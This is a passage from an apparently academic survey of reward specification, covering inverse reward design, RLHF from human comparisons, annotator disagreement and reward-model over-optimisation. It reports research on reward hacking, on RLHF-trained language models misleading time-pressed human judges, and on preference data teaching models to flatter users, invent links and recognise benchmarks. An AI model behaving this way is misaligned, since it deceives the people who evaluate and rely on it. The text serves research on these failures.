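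Suppose the training map has two routes, one over four squares of dirt and the other over three of grass. Alice writes −1 for dirt, −2 for grass and, by omission, 0 for lava, so the robot takes the dirt route. To keep this invented example small, let $\beta=1$, let there be four equally likely candidates, and let Alice choose between two rewards, one leading to each route.

| Candidate true reward | Dirt route | Grass route | Chance she writes the "dirt" reward | Probability afterwards |
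|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Dirt −1, grass −2, lava −10 | −4 | −6 | 88% | 33% |
| Dirt −1, grass −2, lava 0 | −4 | −6 | 88% | 33% |
| Dirt −1, grass −2, lava +10 | −4 | −6 | 88% | 33% |
| Dirt −2, grass −1, lava 0 | −8 | −3 | 0.7% | 0.3% |

Her reward all but rules out a preference for grass, but leaves the three opinions about lava equally likely.

On a new map, the robot can cross two squares of dirt and one of lava, or take a detour over five squares of dirt. The detour is worth −5 under each of the three remaining candidates. The direct route is worth −12, −2 or +8, depending on the candidate. Its average is −2, so a robot that maximises the average would cross the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route with the highest worst-case value, so it takes the detour, whose worst case is −5 rather than −12.

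### The price of caution

In simulated maps where lava covered 5% of the ground, a robot using this kind of planning reliably avoided the lava as long as it had a separate indicator for each terrain. The planning also worked when two sensors whose readings had always matched in training gave conflicting readings. One sensor classified lava as the target and the other classified it as grass, and the robot went to a target that both sensors classified as the target.

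In a harder test, the robot received 50 raw measurements per square instead of the indicators. It still avoided lava when the reward used those measurements directly. When the reward used the output of a program that classified each square as dirt, grass or target, every method did much worse, partly because the program could classify lava as the target. Similarly, a table-clearing robot will be cautious about the owner's crossword only if its measurements distinguish a crossword from the scrap paper it has seen thrown away.

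Caution also has a downside. If Alice would have been delighted with lava, the detour in the example loses 13 points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as unfamiliar lava. A table-clearing robot that had never seen a pizza box might leave any pizza boxes on the table.

Someone also has to choose the reference point against which worst-case planning compares each route, and that choice can change the result. If the reference is the starting position, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. If the reference is average behaviour in training, the robot tries to repeat what it did there. The second choice worked best in a preliminary comparison, but the researchers expected the right choice to depend on the situation.

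No human designers took part in these experiments. The researchers drew the written rewards at random in the simple versions and set them by hand in the harder ones. The results therefore show that the inference can make up for an omission, but not how well it works on the mistakes people make in practice.

### One environment at a time

The same inference can combine several rewards. Designers usually look for one set of weights that works in every training environment, and a change that fixes one environment often breaks another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let people write a separate reward for each environment. A program then treats these rewards as evidence about a single true reward and infers it from all of them together. Their user studies directly test whether this relocation saves people work.

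In the first study, 30 people recruited online used sliders to set the weights for a robot crossing a grid of coloured terrain. Each person used both methods on the same five environments. In the second, 60 people set four weights for a robot arm that had to move around a table, a vase and a person. The researchers timed participants, asked how easy each method was and measured regret, the shortfall from the best possible return, in environments not used in the design.

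Averaged over the two studies, separate design took 51.4% less time, scored 84.6% higher for ease and led to 69.8% less regret. Practice is unlikely to explain the gain, because everyone in the first study did the separate version first, which if anything favoured the usual method. The second study varied the order.

The inference alone might have explained the better quality, so the researchers also applied it to the single rewards. This improved them, but the separate rewards still had significantly lower regret in both studies, so dividing the task itself seems to help.

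Three further studies on the grid, with 80 participants each, tested the limits of the advantage. Across these less favourable conditions, the average reduction was smaller, at 25.7% for time and 43.6% for regret.

| What the researchers varied | Clearest advantage | Little or no advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Number of environments | Five | Three, seven or nine (time only) |
| Terrain types present in each environment | Three or four out of five | Two or all five |
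| Number of rewards that give the right path in each environment | Many | Few (regret only) |

These limits make sense. If every environment contains every kind of terrain, each small problem is as hard as the whole. People write one reward per environment, so the work grows with the number of environments.

On the stages the study measured, separate design meets the definition of a reduction, with better behaviour for less human work. It reduces accidental difficulty, because a program reconciles the weights instead of a person. But the researchers chose the five environments, showed participants the desired path, and asked for a reward that would produce it, so participants didn't have to work out what they wanted or think of situations that might matter.

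### Questions and test cases chosen by the system

A system that can measure its own uncertainty can also ask about it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a program that buys plane tickets. Its user would pay \$5 extra to avoid a stopover and \$3 extra to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the reward until the program picks a \$7 nonstop daytime flight, and never notices that she forgot to penalise overnight flights. Inverse reward design can infer only that the \$7 flight was the best available.

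The program could instead ask her to choose between two rewards she would never have written. One would lead it to buy an \$8 daytime flight and the other a \$6 overnight flight, both with a stopover. Choosing the first would show that avoiding an overnight flight is worth more to her than the difference in price. In tests with 10,000 possible true rewards, even small, randomly chosen questions gave better results in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five answers. Choosing the most informative questions improved the results further. However, a computer simulated all the answers, and Mindermann and colleagues warn that people may struggle to compare two rewards that differ in many ways. They therefore also tried questions in which the designer sets only a few weights at a time.

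In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the system chooses the test situations instead. After the designer writes a reward, the system searches a simulator for the situation in which a new reward from her would reveal the most about her true reward. She sees how the robot would behave there and revises the reward, and the cycle repeats. The task was a simplified motorway merge with two other cars and two traffic cones, which the simulator could arrange in about 274,000 ways.

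Simulated designers reached better rewards this way than by testing random situations or the most crowded ones. Crowding was a poor predictor of where a reward would fail. In one case, the current reward led to a crash on a fairly empty road with two other cars.

He and Dragan then ran the experiment with 14 robotics experts from their own institution, who wrote rewards over four rounds with each method. There was no true reward for comparison, so they counted instances of seven kinds of bad driving, such as collisions, speeding and leaving the road. Rewards written with the system's suggestions led to the fewest instances. In some of the most useful situations, including several in which the car narrowly missed another, the driving would have passed all seven checks, but the experts still recognised it as bad.

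This moves the work of thinking up test cases from the designer to a machine, but she still has to judge them. The study didn't measure whether her total hours fell. The system can also propose only what its simulator contains, so a simulator without newspapers would never produce the crossword. He and Dragan note that failures may go unnoticed if the real world differs too much from the simulator.

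### What someone still has to supply

All these methods need a set of possible rewards that includes something close to the true one. If the robot described terrain only by its colour values, there might be no weighted sum of red, green and blue that matched what Alice wants. Inference would then have only wrong candidates to choose from. A larger set is more likely to include a good candidate but takes more computation, because the program may have to plan a route for every reward that Alice could have written.

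Methods that treat a written reward as evidence also need a model of how designers make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone does not determine a reward. Similarly, a written reward is evidence of what the designer wants only under some assumption about how the two are related. Inverse reward design assumes that the written reward worked well in training. This suits rewards like those in Hungry Thirsty that were valid only in the easy layouts, provided the system has a record of which layouts the designer saw, but it doesn't suit a reward that already led to bad behaviour in training. Inverse reward design also treats errors as random, whereas nearly all the people who trained virtual dogs made the same mistake.

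A researcher can write the error model once and reuse it, so it may add little work per robot. The list of candidates is harder to share between tasks. Users lose out each time the robot, out of caution, declines to do something useful.

### Repairing rewards and learning during use

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) objects that inverse reward design relies on a written reward that is already nearly good enough, and that people find it hard to supply probabilities for a whole set of rewards. Its method starts from one written reward, however bad, and trains a network to add corrections to it.

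In one of the four simulated tasks, a reward for managing a pandemic leaves out the political cost of lockdowns, so the trained policy keeps strict lockdowns even when infections are low. The method pairs runs of that policy with runs of a reference policy, which here imitates real governments, and collects judgements of which run in each pair is better. Training discourages any change to the written reward's scores where it already ranks a pair correctly. Where it ranks a pair wrongly, training favours lowering the worse run's score over raising the better run's.

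Across the four tasks, this method matched or outperformed every alternative tested, including learning a reward from scratch, and generally needed fewer comparisons, so a flawed reward can still save work. But Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues simulated the comparisons, because that many expert judgements would have cost too much. In a task that involved giving insulin to a diabetic patient, performance also eventually got worse when they optimised the repaired reward for longer.

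Another line of work uses no written reward. In an *assistance game*, a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows at the start, and the machine has to infer it from what the person does. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) presents such a game in Minecraft, where the assistant helps someone build a house without seeing the plan. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible plans, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work.

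A standard learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because most of its guesses early in training were wrong and lost points. The new algorithm predicts the goal separately from choosing actions. Working with a simulated person, it cut the number of blocks that person had to place or break from 200 to 158 and raised the share of the house completed from about 71% to 80%. It also reduced the work of real players, who rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. When it built walls too high, a player broke one block and it removed the other extra blocks itself, so the player didn't need to anticipate the mistake. But the researchers had to supply a collection of typical houses and an accurate model of how people build.

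There is also a theoretical argument for leaving part of the specification until later. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study rewards that depend only on outcomes and that designers fix before the system learns about its environment. They prove a lower limit on how much information such a reward must contain for a very capable system to be safe. In their simplest case the limit is

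$$\frac{1}{p}\left[v\log_2\frac{v}{q}+(1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-q}\right]\ \text{bits},$$

where $q$ is the share of outcomes that are safe, $v$ is the required chance of a safe result, and $p$ is the chance that any given outcome is attainable. The designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable, so the reward has to cover many alternatives.

With $q=0.001$, $v=0.5$ and $p$ at one in a million, the limit is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is easy to supply. Marklund and colleagues call the requirement prohibitive because they suppose that describing one safe outcome might take terabytes and that a reward might have to cover millions or billions of safe outcomes. The proof also assumes that learning about one outcome, or one group of similar outcomes, reveals nothing about the others. Alice's dislike of grass carries over from one map to the next, so her reward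 needs far less information.

Where the assumptions do hold, caution alone doesn't avoid the limit, because the worst score among candidates settled in advance is itself a reward fixed in advance. Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the reward during use, through the designer's feedback, the system's questions and what it learns from its surroundings. They argue this would reduce the work needed at the start, but leave open when it would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

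## Learning a reward model from human comparisons

Designers can also learn a reward from people's judgements of behaviour instead of writing one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) made this work with deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. One of their motivating examples is a robot that cleans a table. It isn't clear how to define a suitable reward from the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation often produces behaviour that earns reward without doing what the designers wanted. The researchers instead showed people pairs of short video clips and asked which was better.

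### From choices to numbers

Three processes run at the same time. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to earn more of the reward that the current reward model predicts. A program sends a person pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, of the policy's behaviour, and the person picks one, calls them equal or says they can't be compared. The reward model trains on all the answers so far. Collecting answers throughout training keeps the policy from exploiting a reward model that has stopped learning.

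To train on choices, the reward model needs a rule that connects them to rewards. Christiano and colleagues used the *Bradley–Terry model*, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If $R(A)$ is the total reward the network predicts for clip A, the predicted chance that the person prefers A to B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}.$$

Suppose the network gives a total reward of 2 to a clip of the robot lowering a plate into the sink and 1 to a clip of it dropping the plate in. The predicted chance that the owner prefers the first clip is $e^2/(e^2+e^1)$, or about 73%. Chess ratings work the same way. The difference between two players' ratings determines the predicted chance that one beats the other.

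Training then minimises the loss

$$-\sum \log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected}),$$

summed over all the answered comparisons. If the owner picks the first clip, the loss is $-\ln 0.73$, or 0.31. If she picks the second, it is 1.31, so an answer that the network thought unlikely changes it more. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because they make some mistakes however obvious the choice. This lowers the prediction in the example to 71% and keeps every prediction below 95%.

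Only differences between rewards affect these probabilities. If the clips are equally long, adding the same constant to the reward at every step leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the comparisons can't determine that constant. Christiano and colleagues choose it so that the average reward is zero. But as in the example of the robot walking to a door, this constant can decide whether an agent finishes its task or avoids finishing, so an engineer still has to think about it wherever runs can end early.

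### Why judging might be easier

A person can recognise a backflip without being able to describe one in terms of joints and forces. Christiano and colleagues were unsure how anyone would write a reward for backflips, but they trained a simulated robot to do them from about an hour of feedback. For their standard tasks, they gave contractors a description of one or two sentences. Each comparison took the contractors three to five seconds, and each task took them between 30 minutes and five hours. The contractors judged less than 1% of what the agents did.

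*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) turned this approach into a research programme that rests on two assumptions. The first is that a system can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. Most people learn what others want, and machine learning has already captured other concepts that are hard to define, such as the difference between a cat and a dog. Some intentions may have no precise definition, in which case learning would be the only way to convey them.

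Leike and colleagues also assume that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They draw an analogy to computer science, where finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once can take exponentially long with known algorithms, but checking a proposed trip is quick. They acknowledge that judging a bare yes or no can be as hard as answering the question, though evaluation is usually easier again if the user also asks for an explanation.

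If the second assumption holds, the learning algorithm works out which actions led to a good result, so the user doesn't have to. This would remove much of the difficulty that made the experts fail in Hungry Thirsty. They had to predict how four numbers would affect an agent's behavior, whereas a judge only has to say which of two runs went better.

Short clips bring back part of the difficulty, though. A clip of the robot carrying a plate towards the sink doesn't show the finished job, so the owner may choose it because it looks promising. On some tasks, human comparisons trained better policies than the real reward did, and Christiano and colleagues suggest that people's answers may have provided better guidance along the way. But this guidance becomes part of the learned reward, without the cancellation that makes a shaping potential safe.

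### One set of comparisons, used two ways

The spacecraft study by Muslimani and colleagues allows a direct comparison between tuning a reward by hand and learning it. Practitioners who saw an alignment score tuned better rewards than those who didn't. Both groups watched 15 of the domain expert's comparisons and could check whether their weights gave a higher return to the clip the expert preferred. So the gain came from adding one summary number to information they all had.

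The researchers then used a program to learn the eight weights from the expert's 148 comparisons. They tried the Bradley–Terry loss and a new loss based on the alignment score.

| Source of the eight weights | Landings on the pad | Standard error (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Default reward supplied with the task | 100% | 0 |
| Learned with the new loss | 70% | 12 |
| Tuned by practitioners with the score | 63% | 18 |
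| Learned with the Bradley–Terry loss | 50% | 17 |
| Tuned by practitioners without the score | 20% | 20 |

The differences among the three middle rows could be due to chance. Learning the weights did about as well as assisted tuning, without needing a practitioner to make dozens of adjustments. Both methods needed the expert's comparisons, so learning the weights reduced the specification burden in the stages the study covers.

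The savings depended on work others had already done. The task's designers had chosen eight suitable features, and the designers' own weights worked every time. The expert was one of the paper's authors, so nobody had to find an expert or explain the task to one. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Muslimani and colleagues also trained reward models without ready-made features. They used an average of 5,700 comparisons per annotator, derived from people's ratings. The resulting policies earned about 1,000 points, compared with about 2,500 for policies trained on the task's own reward.

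Choosing a loss also takes expertise. In the racing game Gran Turismo, the researchers ranked laps by time and tried to learn how much weight to give a car's progress. Some pairs of laps didn't fit the model, and under the Bradley–Terry loss they had so much influence in the wrong direction that the weight stalled at 0.5. The new loss limits the influence of such pairs, which raised the weight to 7.0 and produced faster laps.

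### Faults the judge cannot see

The most serious objection to learning from comparisons is that people can penalise only the faults they notice. Leike and colleagues list outcomes that an unaided person may be unable to judge, including machine code, a company's computer network, a folded protein and the delayed effects of a new gene on an ecosystem.

Leike and colleagues propose training AI assistants on narrower tasks and having them help with the judging. Someone judging a novel, for instance, could have one assistant summarise the plot and another check the grammar. But the user then has to divide the evaluation into parts without leaving anything out, since the system may do anything with an aspect that nobody checks. Leike and colleagues leave open whether the assistants' mistakes would accumulate from one round to the next.

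People also miss faults in more ordinary work when they are short of time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave 35 people three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long passage was correct, with a language model arguing for one of them. The task was deliberately hard, since the wrong answer was always the most tempting one available. People were wrong 41–43% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and were wrong about 31% of the time.

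Wen and colleagues then trained the models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), as this approach is usually called for language models. The judges' error rates rose to 48–59% for answers and 46% for programs, while the models hardly improved at the tasks. However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code, and in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* they report major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one experiment, they found no support for the original claim. They describe their counter-evidence as partial, so it is unsettled whether ordinary RLHF has this effect. Their criticism concerns the training, so it does little to undermine the error rates measured before training.

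More time for each judgement would help, but it costs more. Wen and colleagues paid \$1.50 to \$3 for each judgement about a passage and \$1 to \$9 for each judgement about a program. Christiano and colleagues used 700 comparisons for each simulated robot, which takes about 47 minutes at four seconds each. With the time limit and pay in Wen and colleagues' programming study, 700 judgements would take up to 117 hours and cost up to \$6,300.

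### How often judges agree

People sometimes disagree with their own earlier answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten people to repeat 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days, and they preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. They did so 73.9% of the time when they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". Removing a few careless people probably wouldn't solve this, because in the data that *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines, inconsistency varies gradually from person to person, with no separate group of bad annotators.

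One remedy is to ask several people about each pair. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, recruited 16 experts with at least a master's degree to compare long AI-written research reports. At least three experts judged each of more than 5,000 pairs and the majority decided the label, so the dataset required over 15,000 judgements. Lv and colleagues still consider collecting these comparisons easier than having experts write criteria for every query.

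A majority vote works well if people disagree only because they make independent mistakes. For example, if three people are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time. Similarly, Muslimani and colleagues prove that, in an idealised limit, labelling errors don't change which reward their new loss selects, as long as the wrong answer is always less likely than the right one.

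But many disagreements aren't careless mistakes. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) examined comparisons of chatbot answers that two paid crowdworkers and two screened experts had each judged. The two experts gave different labels on 50.1% of the items, though in some cases one of them had marked a tie. Even on items where each pair agreed, the experts and the crowdworkers gave different labels 23.6% of the time and picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Hiring more crowdworkers won't remove that difference. The difference cancelled out when Jha used the labels to rank six chatbots, but a reward model learns from individual items, and Jha suspects that the model would inherit it.

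*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) traces mental health experts' disagreements about the safety of AI answers to their different clinical philosophies. Averaging their ratings may produce a position that none of them holds. Someone has to decide whose view the reward model should reflect, and collecting more comparisons can't settle that question.

Developers can raise agreement by putting more work into each label or by discarding unclear cases. A small group of PhD students compared outputs for *Omni-Reward* (2025), and the project dropped 15% of its samples because the students could not reach a consensus on them. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to score proposals for AI safety research, discuss their disagreements with a partner and score again. Estimated agreement rose from 53% before discussion to 68% for the judgements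 that researchers were confident about afterwards. It reached 77% when Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs with a clear gap in scores.

Discarding close cases leaves the comparisons people agree on most readily, which may be the least informative for training. Lv and colleagues chose pairs of good reports because a reward model learns little about finer distinctions from comparing a strong report with an obviously weak one.

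### What judges believe about the system

A judge's answer also depends on what she expects the system's actions to cause. Shaheen, West and Zhang, in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested this in an experiment with 211 people, mostly students. Participants helped plan a route for an elf who wanted to reach a cookie without falling into holes. The researchers randomly assigned them to be told either that the ground was stable or that it was slippery near the edges. Everyone had the same goal, and nobody saw the elf move.

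People who thought the edges were dangerous favoured routes farther from them, whether they compared two routes, dragged a route to correct it or placed obstacles to make the elf plan again. Changing the form of feedback therefore didn't remove the effect.

Reward learning normally assumes that the judge knows how the world works. If the table's owner wrongly believes that the robot will chip her plates when it carries two at once, she will prefer clips in which it carries one. The reward model may then give higher reward to slow clearing, as if she liked slowness itself. She would have to know more about the robot's grip to give a better answer. Her choices are an example of the problem Armstrong and Mindermann described, that the same behaviour fits several combinations of wishes and mistakes.

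The experiment used a simple grid and told people something drastically false about it. In practice, false beliefs may be subtler, and watching the robot might correct some of them. Shaheen and colleagues point out that a cautious judge could also prevent the robot from ever trying the action that would prove her wrong.

### Traits that preference data reward by accident

A comparison records which answer won but not why. If winning answers also tend to contain more bold type, a model can learn to use bold type. *Anatomy of Post-Training* looks for such unintended patterns before training starts. It uses tools that detect which concepts are active inside a language model as it processes text, and measures which are more active for the preferred answers than for the rejected ones in Dolci, a widely used open preference dataset. It then checks its predictions by training a version of Meta's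 Llama-3.1-8B directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

For broad traits, the predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in how the model changed. For traits tied to particular kinds of prompt, they accounted for 58%. Several of the lessons were ones that few developers would choose:

- comply with some unsafe requests;
- format answers heavily, with tables, emoji and bold type;
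- flatter users who propose speculative ideas in physics;
- add web links on sensitive topics, nearly all of them invented;
- recognise which benchmark a question comes from.

After training, the model refused fewer harmful requests. It also refused fewer harmless ones, so it had learned something useful from the data along with the fault.

Some unwanted traits were easier to correct than others. Removing the relevant passages, or subtracting a score for the trait from the reward, returned heavy formatting towards its earlier level with little loss of ability. But correcting one kind of formatting often changed the others too. Of the four narrower traits the researchers tried to correct, only invented links fell by a statistically clear amount. In one case they deleted the examples from which the model had learned to write questionable fan fiction, but training still strengthened the habit,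 perhaps through related examples that remained.

This kind of audit moves some of the checking to before training, when a fault may be easier to fix. It also requires someone to say which traits are unwanted. The auditor has to decide, for example, whether bold type should count, which the people choosing between two answers never have to do.

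## What optimisation does to a learned reward model

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons they held back from its training. Those comparisons come from the same source as the training data, so a good result shows only that the model scores similar behaviour accurately. Training a policy on the model then pushes the policy towards whatever behaviour scores highest, which may be a kind that hardly appears in the training or test data.

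*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example in which a language model answered the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" thousands of times. A small reward model picked the answer it scored highest. A much larger reward model, which had labelled the small one's training data, also scored the answers.

| Answers to choose from | Answer picked | Small model's score | Large model's score |
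|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado full of sharp debris | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole that damages passing vehicles | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The small reward model picked the right answer from ten candidates, but from a hundred it picked "tornado", which it scored nearly four times as high. The large model also makes mistakes, rating "pothole" above "sponge".

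### What a low test error guarantees

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024), Fluri, Lang and colleagues prove that a low enough average error on the test data guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error, however small, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward model that accurate can still produce a policy with high regret.

A rough calculation shows why both statements hold. Let $\delta$ be the model's average error on the test data, and let $q$ be the share of that data showing the rarest behaviour. Even if all the error falls on that behaviour, the model misjudges it by at most $\delta/q$. The model might overrate a bad policy and underrate the best policy by that much each, so the regret per step is at most $2\delta/q$.

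Suppose 0.1% of the test clips show the table-clearing robot sweeping dishes onto the floor. The model overrates those clips by 10 points per step and scores every other clip correctly. Its average error is 0.01, but a policy that always sweeps collects 10 undeserved points at every step. To guarantee a regret of at most 0.1 per step, the average error would have to be at most 0.00005. If no test clip shows sweeping, the test error puts no limit on how much the model overrates it.

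RLHF usually penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point, which makes rare behaviour less likely to become common. Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems persist even with such penalties.

More data of the same kind may not help either. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes a 2023 result by Banghua Zhu and colleagues for simple linear rewards. With more comparisons, the estimated reward converges on the true one, yet a policy trained on the estimate can still fail. Training on a pessimistic estimate, which lowers the reward wherever the data leaves it uncertain, succeeds if the data covers enough of the relevant behaviour. The same kind of caution kept Alice's robot out of the lava, and here too it presumably leads the policy to avoid unfamiliar things that are good.

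In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested whether learned rewards can be reused. They trained a reward model and a policy together, as Christiano and colleagues did, then froze the reward model and trained a new policy on it from scratch. In one task, a simulated robot had to run. When the first policy got more practice between rounds of comparisons, it ran better, but new policies trained on the finished reward model did worse.

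McKinney and colleagues suspect that the extra practice left the reward model with too many examples of good running and too few of the stumbling that every new policy starts with. The number of comparisons was the same throughout. In a second task, an agent had to stay in one of two rooms, and the reward model sometimes gave high scores to places in the other room that its data hardly covered. Averaging five reward models removed those failures.

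Both tasks were simple and a program made all the comparisons. If the finding holds more widely, though, it weakens the case for amortisation. A household that buys a robot with a different learning algorithm might be unable to use a reward model that worked well for its old robot. Checking the first policy wouldn't reveal the problem, because that policy behaves well.

### Over-optimisation curves

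Gao and colleagues also measured how the damage grows with optimisation. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth, or *gold reward*. This model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they used most of these to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

They optimised against each proxy in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by *best-of-$n$*, which has the language model write $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, as in the riddle.

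To measure how far a policy has moved from where it started, they used the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. Take each answer the new policy gives, find how many times likelier the new policy is to give it than the old one was, and average the logarithms of those ratios. For best-of-$n$ they calculate it as $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, the average gold reward closely followed

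$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects how much optimisation helps at first, and $\beta$ reflects how quickly the proxy's faults undo the gain. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gold reward is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the peak is at $d = 2$.

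| $d$ | Answers to choose from ($n$) | Average gold reward |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 24 million | 0 |

Choosing among 22,000 answers is therefore no better than choosing among six, and choosing among 24 million is no better than taking the first answer, even though the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

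Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the noise varies as much as the true reward does, and both follow a bell curve, half of every point gained on the proxy is real, so the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy but never turns down. Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to faults that appear outside the training data. For instance, longer answers might always be better in the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length after it has stopped being useful. Asking more people about the same pairs would reduce the noise, but it probably wouldn't prevent these faults.

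Larger reward models and more comparisons both gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but peaked at almost the same distance. A penalty on KL divergence had only the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

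Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that train the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits their results, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward. Correcting for answer length did not relieve the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

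Stopping at the peak would avoid the fall, and some theory supports stopping early. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, even a reward function with very little information about what the designer wants can improve on uninformed behaviour if optimisation is weak enough. The theorem doesn't specify how weak. Gao and colleagues could see the peak because they had the gold reward. A developer with a real product has to find it by having people judge the policy's output during training, which adds to the checking the reward model was supposed to reduce.

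### More comparisons, and newer ones

A developer who wants a higher peak can collect more comparisons. Aouad and colleagues calculated how much that helps and tested the calculation with larger models. Their gold reward came from a model with 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. They increased the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000 and measured the highest gold reward each proxy could reach on new prompts.

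The best achievable gain grew very slowly, roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, then starting from a thousand comparisons, using 500 times as many would raise the gain by about 40%, and doubling the gain would take a trillion. The fitted curves also include a constant, so these figures are only illustrative. The pattern held for every size of proxy, and also when noise had reversed a third of the labels, although the fit was then a little looser. A plain logarithm fitted nearly as well in most cases, while growth in proportion to $M$ or its square root fitted much worse.

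Their theory gives the gain an upper limit of roughly

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min(\log M, K)},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of the true reward among answers and $K$ is the KL divergence that training allows. A developer should therefore let $K$ grow with $\log M$. A smaller $K$ wastes some of the data, and a larger one invites over-optimisation. The proof assumes that the quality of one answer reveals nothing about the quality of another, which is plainly untrue of real answers. The experiment did not depend on that assumption, but it used neither human judges nor ordinary policy training, since it selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written.

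Developers can also collect newer comparisons that cover behaviour the policy has since learned. After a round of training, they collect judgements of the current policy's output, retrain the reward model and optimise again. Gao and colleagues predicted the benefit from their curve. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance $d/k$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same, the final gold reward is $\beta d\log k$ higher than with a single round. The second round adds $0.69\beta d$, the third $0.41\beta d$ and the fourth $0.29\beta d$.

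Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds, using a 7-billion-parameter model in place of human judges. Strong optimisation drove the gold reward below zero after one round, but at the same distance the reward stayed positive after four. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, which is roughly consistent with the formula. Some over-optimisation remained after the fourth round in every variant they tried.

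Two choices made a large difference. The reward model did best when it trained on the comparisons from all the rounds so far, though this means each round takes more compute than the last. The policy did best when it started each round from its original state. Policies that carried on from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation, even with a better reward model. The models were very small (410 million parameters for the policy and at most 160 million for the reward models), so larger ones may recover more easily.

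Repeated rounds make a learned reward less exploitable, but each round needs new comparisons. Whether that takes less human work than getting the reward right at the start depends on how many rounds a task needs. These experiments used no human judges, so they don't measure the hours that judging would take.

### Means treated as ends

In all the experiments with a gold reward, that reward is true by definition, and any label errors are random. Gao and colleagues point out that real labels may also fail to match what people want, and that their curves don't account for this. Such a mismatch can arise because people make the same choice for different reasons. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them and want to be healthy. An assistant that can't tell the difference might cook more vegetables for someone who would much rather have a healthier ice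 cream.

In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) use a three-state world to show how much harm this confusion can do. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. To reach the goal, where the reward is $M$, it has to pass through a middle state, where the reward is $-1$. After the goal it always returns to the common state.

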